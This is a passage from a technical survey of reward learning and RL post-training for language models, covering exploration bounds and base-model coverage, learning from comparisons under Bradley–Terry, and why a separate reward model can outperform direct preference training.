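Free resets aren't enough to make the search efficient. The bound for MMDP, which tries random actions from expert states, contains a factor of A², where A is the number of actions. For a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that factor is 2.5 billion. Almost every random token produces nonsense, so a practical method needs some way to restrict the search to sensible continuations.

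Demonstrations also remain necessary. Bounds that grow with the number of states S are useless here, because every partial text is a separate state and the learner rarely sees the same long text twice. Foster, Block and Misra's bounds are more relevant because they depend on the number of candidate policies instead, and one network chooses every token. But people give many different answers to the same prompt, so the slower 1/ε² rate for experts who randomise is likely to apply.

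The reward remains ambiguous even when the learner knows the transitions. If people wrote as Boltzmann-rational experts with a known reliability, the learner could infer each answer's reward from its frequency, up to a constant for each prompt. But people often write clichés without thinking highly of them, so a learner that treats frequency as quality would misjudge the reward no matter how much text it had.

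### How the base model limits the search

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, study the search for a good policy when the learner starts from a pretrained base model. They count reward queries, which may require a human rater, separately from samples drawn from the language model. The learner gets no demonstrations, so the analysis covers the RL part of the problem but not how to infer a reward from behaviour. The goal is a policy whose value, minus λ times its KL divergence from the base model, is within ε of the best achievable.

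The number of samples depends on the coverage coefficient, which is the largest value of

π*(y | x) / π_base(y | x)

over all prompts x and answers y, where π* is the best policy with the penalty included. If the coefficient is 1,000, the best policy gives some answer 1,000 times as often as the base model does.

To prove the lower bound, Foster and colleagues hide one high-reward answer among many others. The learner can sample from the base model until the answer appears, which takes about as many samples as the coverage coefficient. It can instead guess the weights of the reward's d features, which takes exponentially many guesses in d. Otherwise, it must query rewards for a substantial fraction of all possible answers.

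The penalty limits how bad coverage can be. If the largest reward is R, the coverage coefficient is at most exp(R/λ), because a policy that moves further from the base model would lose more to the penalty than it could gain in reward. This limit is about 22,000 when R/λ is 10 and about 2.5 × 10³⁰ when it is 70.

Poor coverage doesn't have to increase the number of reward queries. The paper's algorithm, SpannerSampling, draws many answers from the base model and, in its first phase, asks for rewards only when their features differ enough from those it has already scored. For small ε, it needs on the order of R²d²/(λε) reward queries regardless of coverage. Only the number of samples grows with the coverage coefficient, so poor coverage adds computation but no work for human raters.

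Exploring from partial answers can reduce the computation further. Suppose the best policy makes each of 100 tokens in an answer twice as probable as the base model does. The coefficient is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, for the whole answer, but 2 for a single token. Foster and colleagues give an algorithm whose computation depends on the single-token coefficient. It assumes that the best policy has a particular token-by-token form, which doesn't hold for every reward that is linear in the features. They describe this result as a proof of concept because its dependence on the other quantities is much worse.

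In experiments, poor coverage quickly becomes a practical obstacle. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) used extra training to raise or lower a model's initial chance of producing a target text, then applied RL that rewarded only success. Models that almost never produced the target failed to learn it. Among unmodified models, one with an initial success rate of about 3.5% made no progress for 40 steps and then learned, while a smaller one at about 0.5% failed completely. In a hypothetical batch of 64 samples, the first model would have a 90% chance of at least one success and the smaller one 27%. The two models also differ in size and generation, so coverage may not explain the whole difference.

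### Learning from comparisons

Most reward learning for language models uses comparisons, in which a person picks the better of two answers to the same prompt. Their main advantage is that the learner can ask about behaviour the expert would never demonstrate. At the fork, an optimal expert's demonstrations can't distinguish the left-room reward from the habit reward. We could tell them apart by asking the expert to compare an episode where it plays a and ends up in the right room with one where it plays b and ends up in the left room. It would prefer the episode with b under the left-room reward and the one with a under the habit reward.

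The usual Bradley–Terry model assumes that a rater prefers answer y to answer y′ with probability

1 / (1 + exp(r(y′) − r(y))).

If y has a reward 1 higher than y′, the rater chooses it 73% of the time. Estimating this difference with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 510 comparisons of the pair. If people wrote answers with probability proportional to exp(r), the learner could get the same precision from about 510 demonstrations that were either y or y′. But if only one answer in a million is either of these, the learner would need about 510 million demonstrations in total. A reward model shares information between similar answers, so it needs far less data of either kind, but comparisons still let the learner choose which answers to compare.

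In *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues use linear programming to estimate a set of rewards from a fixed dataset, combining demonstrations and comparisons. With good enough coverage, on the order of SA/ε² expert trajectories are enough to guarantee that the expert's policy is within ε of optimal under every reward in the set. Comparisons add only linear constraints, so the problem stays easy to solve. They also help exclude uninformative rewards such as zero. Kim and colleagues also bound how well the learned reward predicts new comparisons, without assuming the Bradley–Terry model. The factor of SA rules out applying the method directly to text, where a learner would have to describe answers by features instead.

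Comparisons are harder to model when they come from several people. Suppose three raters rank three summaries in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No reward function can reproduce these majorities, however many comparisons the learner collects. Swamy and colleagues point out that the Bradley–Terry assumption isn't reasonable for pooled data, although most of their analysis relies on it.

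### Why a separate reward model can help

A developer can train a policy directly on comparisons, or first fit a reward model to them and then train the policy on that model with RL. The direct method looks more efficient, because neither the reward model nor the text the policy generates adds any information to the comparisons. With demonstrations, the corresponding choice is between cloning and IRL. The 2025 review *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* treats IRL as a general approach to training language models after pretraining.

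Swamy and colleagues prove that direct training and RL on a learned reward give the same policy under ideal conditions. Suppose the reward model can represent the functions log π(y | x) for policies π in the policy class, and no others. The best-fitting reward is then log π̂, where π̂ is the policy that direct training would find. Running RL on this reward with an entropy bonus gives back π̂, because the objective equals minus the KL divergence from π̂. For demonstrations, they prove that a linear version of self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), which treats human text as preferred to the model's own text, has the same expected gradient as ordinary cloning.

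In practice, the two-stage method and direct training performed differently when Swamy and colleagues used them to train models to summarise posts. Both methods used the same comparisons, starting model and optimiser. For the two-stage method, they sampled 25 summaries per prompt, ranked them with the reward model and trained the policy on the best and worst. With GPT-4o as judge, the two-stage method's win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher than that of direct training, and the gap stayed about the same as they varied the amount of data. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for the second stage barely helped, so extra samples alone don't seem to explain the difference.

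"All Roads Lead to Likelihood" proposes that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. If so, a network can learn a simple reward from relatively few comparisons, and RL only has to consider policies that are optimal for simple rewards, while direct training searches the whole policy class. This resembles MB-AIL's advantage over behavioral cloning when there are few plausible rewards and many plausible policies.

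Their further tests support this explanation. When summaries were two words long, which made writing them about as easy as judging them, the two-stage method gained only about 1 point. It gained nothing when the reward was word overlap with a human reference summary. Judging by this measure requires knowing the reference, and anyone who knows it can copy it. Reward models much smaller than the policy also ranked summaries nearly as well as reward models of the policy's size. All these comparisons used three training runs and one type of task.

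Swamy and colleagues found that a reward model built from a policy's log-probabilities is less accurate than a separate one, and suggested that this is because it has to learn something as complex as writing answers. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) challenges that suggestion by proving that such a model can learn to judge answers without learning to produce them. In its experiment, models accurately checked whether a route visits every point of a network exactly once and returns to the start, but couldn't find such routes. So the lower accuracy must have another cause, at least in tasks like this one. The result doesn't refute the advantage of the two-stage method.

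*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) trains language models with rewards from pairwise comparisons. The trained model's win rate against its own base model was 54.6% at 0.6 billion parameters and 75.2% at 14 billion. This is consistent with the idea that the gap between judging and writing matters more in larger models, but larger models could also benefit more from training for other reasons.

### Warnings or artefacts

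One view is that the worst-case bounds are so large only because they cover many problems unlike human tasks. The locomotion results support this view, because the robots' rewards probably vary gradually, unlike those in the tree. Similarly, pretrained language models make many good answers likely before reward learning begins. If human rewards are also simpler than the behaviour they produce, a learner faces a much smaller class of problems than the bounds cover.

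The other view is that the bounds show what can go wrong when such structure is missing. The zero scores in the mazes and the failure of the model with a 0.5% success rate are ordinary examples of searches that found too little reward. The evidence for helpful structure also comes mainly from familiar situations. Swamy and colleagues doubt that either policies or reward models generalise well far from their training data, and cite evidence that optimising a learned reward too strongly can make results worse.

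The argument that the bounds are artefacts is strongest for exploration, where a better base model or a smoother reward can remove most of the difficulty. It is weaker for ambiguity, which appears even in a fork with three states. Suppose the preferred summary in every comparison is both longer and more accurate. A reward for length and a reward for accuracy then fit the data equally well, and RL on the length reward produces long summaries whether or not they are accurate. More comparisons of this kind won't distinguish the two rewards, but comparing short, accurate summaries with long, inaccurate ones would, because the rewards then predict different choices.
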